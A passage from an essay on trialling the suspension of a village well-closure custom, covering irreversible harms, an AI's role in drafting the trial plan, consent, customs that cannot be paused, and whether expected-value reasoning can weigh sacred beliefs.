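The office should then ask which of these harms would outlast the trial. Salt in a well can take years to clear, even if the well is closed again. A hydrologist should therefore lower a salinity meter before anyone opens the well, but winter refilling can be tested during the trial.

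The AI can also write the plan. It might propose measuring the water through one closed autumn for comparison, suggest a depth at which to stop, and work out how many villages the district would need to tell a real effect from the weather. Its suggestions will lean towards what instruments can measure, so somebody should ask each household every month what has changed, without supplying a list of possible answers.

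If many villages also recorded the AI's forecasts before opening their wells, officials could learn how often its forecasts of "no effect" were right, which they cannot do now. These records would cover only harms that people could see within the trial.

### Objections to trials

One objection is that a trial is still an experiment on the people of a village. The calculation averages over possible outcomes, but each household gets only one, and it could be bad water. A family can't withdraw from an experiment on the only well, as a patient can from a drug trial. The people who carry and drink the water, including those whom a meeting of household heads might overlook, would have to agree to both the trial and its stopping rule. The office could make agreement easier by promising to truck in water if the well fails, which would shift some of the risk to itself.

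Another objection is that some customs survive only if nobody ever suspends them. Popper remarked that social life needs things that "must be so and cannot be otherwise". After a trial, the villagers would know that the closure can be suspended, and each October someone might ask for another year off. A family that has kept a vow for two centuries can't pause it for a year and then resume an unbroken vow. For customs like these, r is close to zero, and a trial carries almost the same risk as permanent removal. The closure may be partly of this kind if its function is to show neighbours how far they can rely on each other.

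Many customs have interruptions built in, though. The ra'ui on Rarotonga's Nikao shore, in place since 1998, was lifted for a month in February 2000 and then reimposed, and as far as Hoffmann reports, this did not harm the rule. Before any trial, the village could ask whether the well has ever opened early, for a wedding or a fire, and what happened the next year. If it has, the village has already had something like a trial, and the closure continued afterwards.

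The hardest objection is that expected value can't measure what people hold sacred. Someone who believes the closed month honours the dead will not accept that 15.36 units of saved work make up for breaking it, and may find the suggestion insulting. If the office enters a huge number for that belief, the calculation always favours the closure, and if it enters zero, the calculation ignores the belief. Popper, as quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denied that one person's pain could be outweighed by another's pleasure. On that view, even weighing one household's spoiled water against the hours that eighty others save is a mistake.

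The office can respond by comparing only the effects that villagers are willing to trade against one another, such as hours of carrying and the risk of a dry winter, and letting them say what lies outside the comparison. Some will probably call a rule sacred merely because it suits them. Nobody in the village has called the closed month sacred so far, but the office didn't say in its letter to the AI whether anyone had asked.
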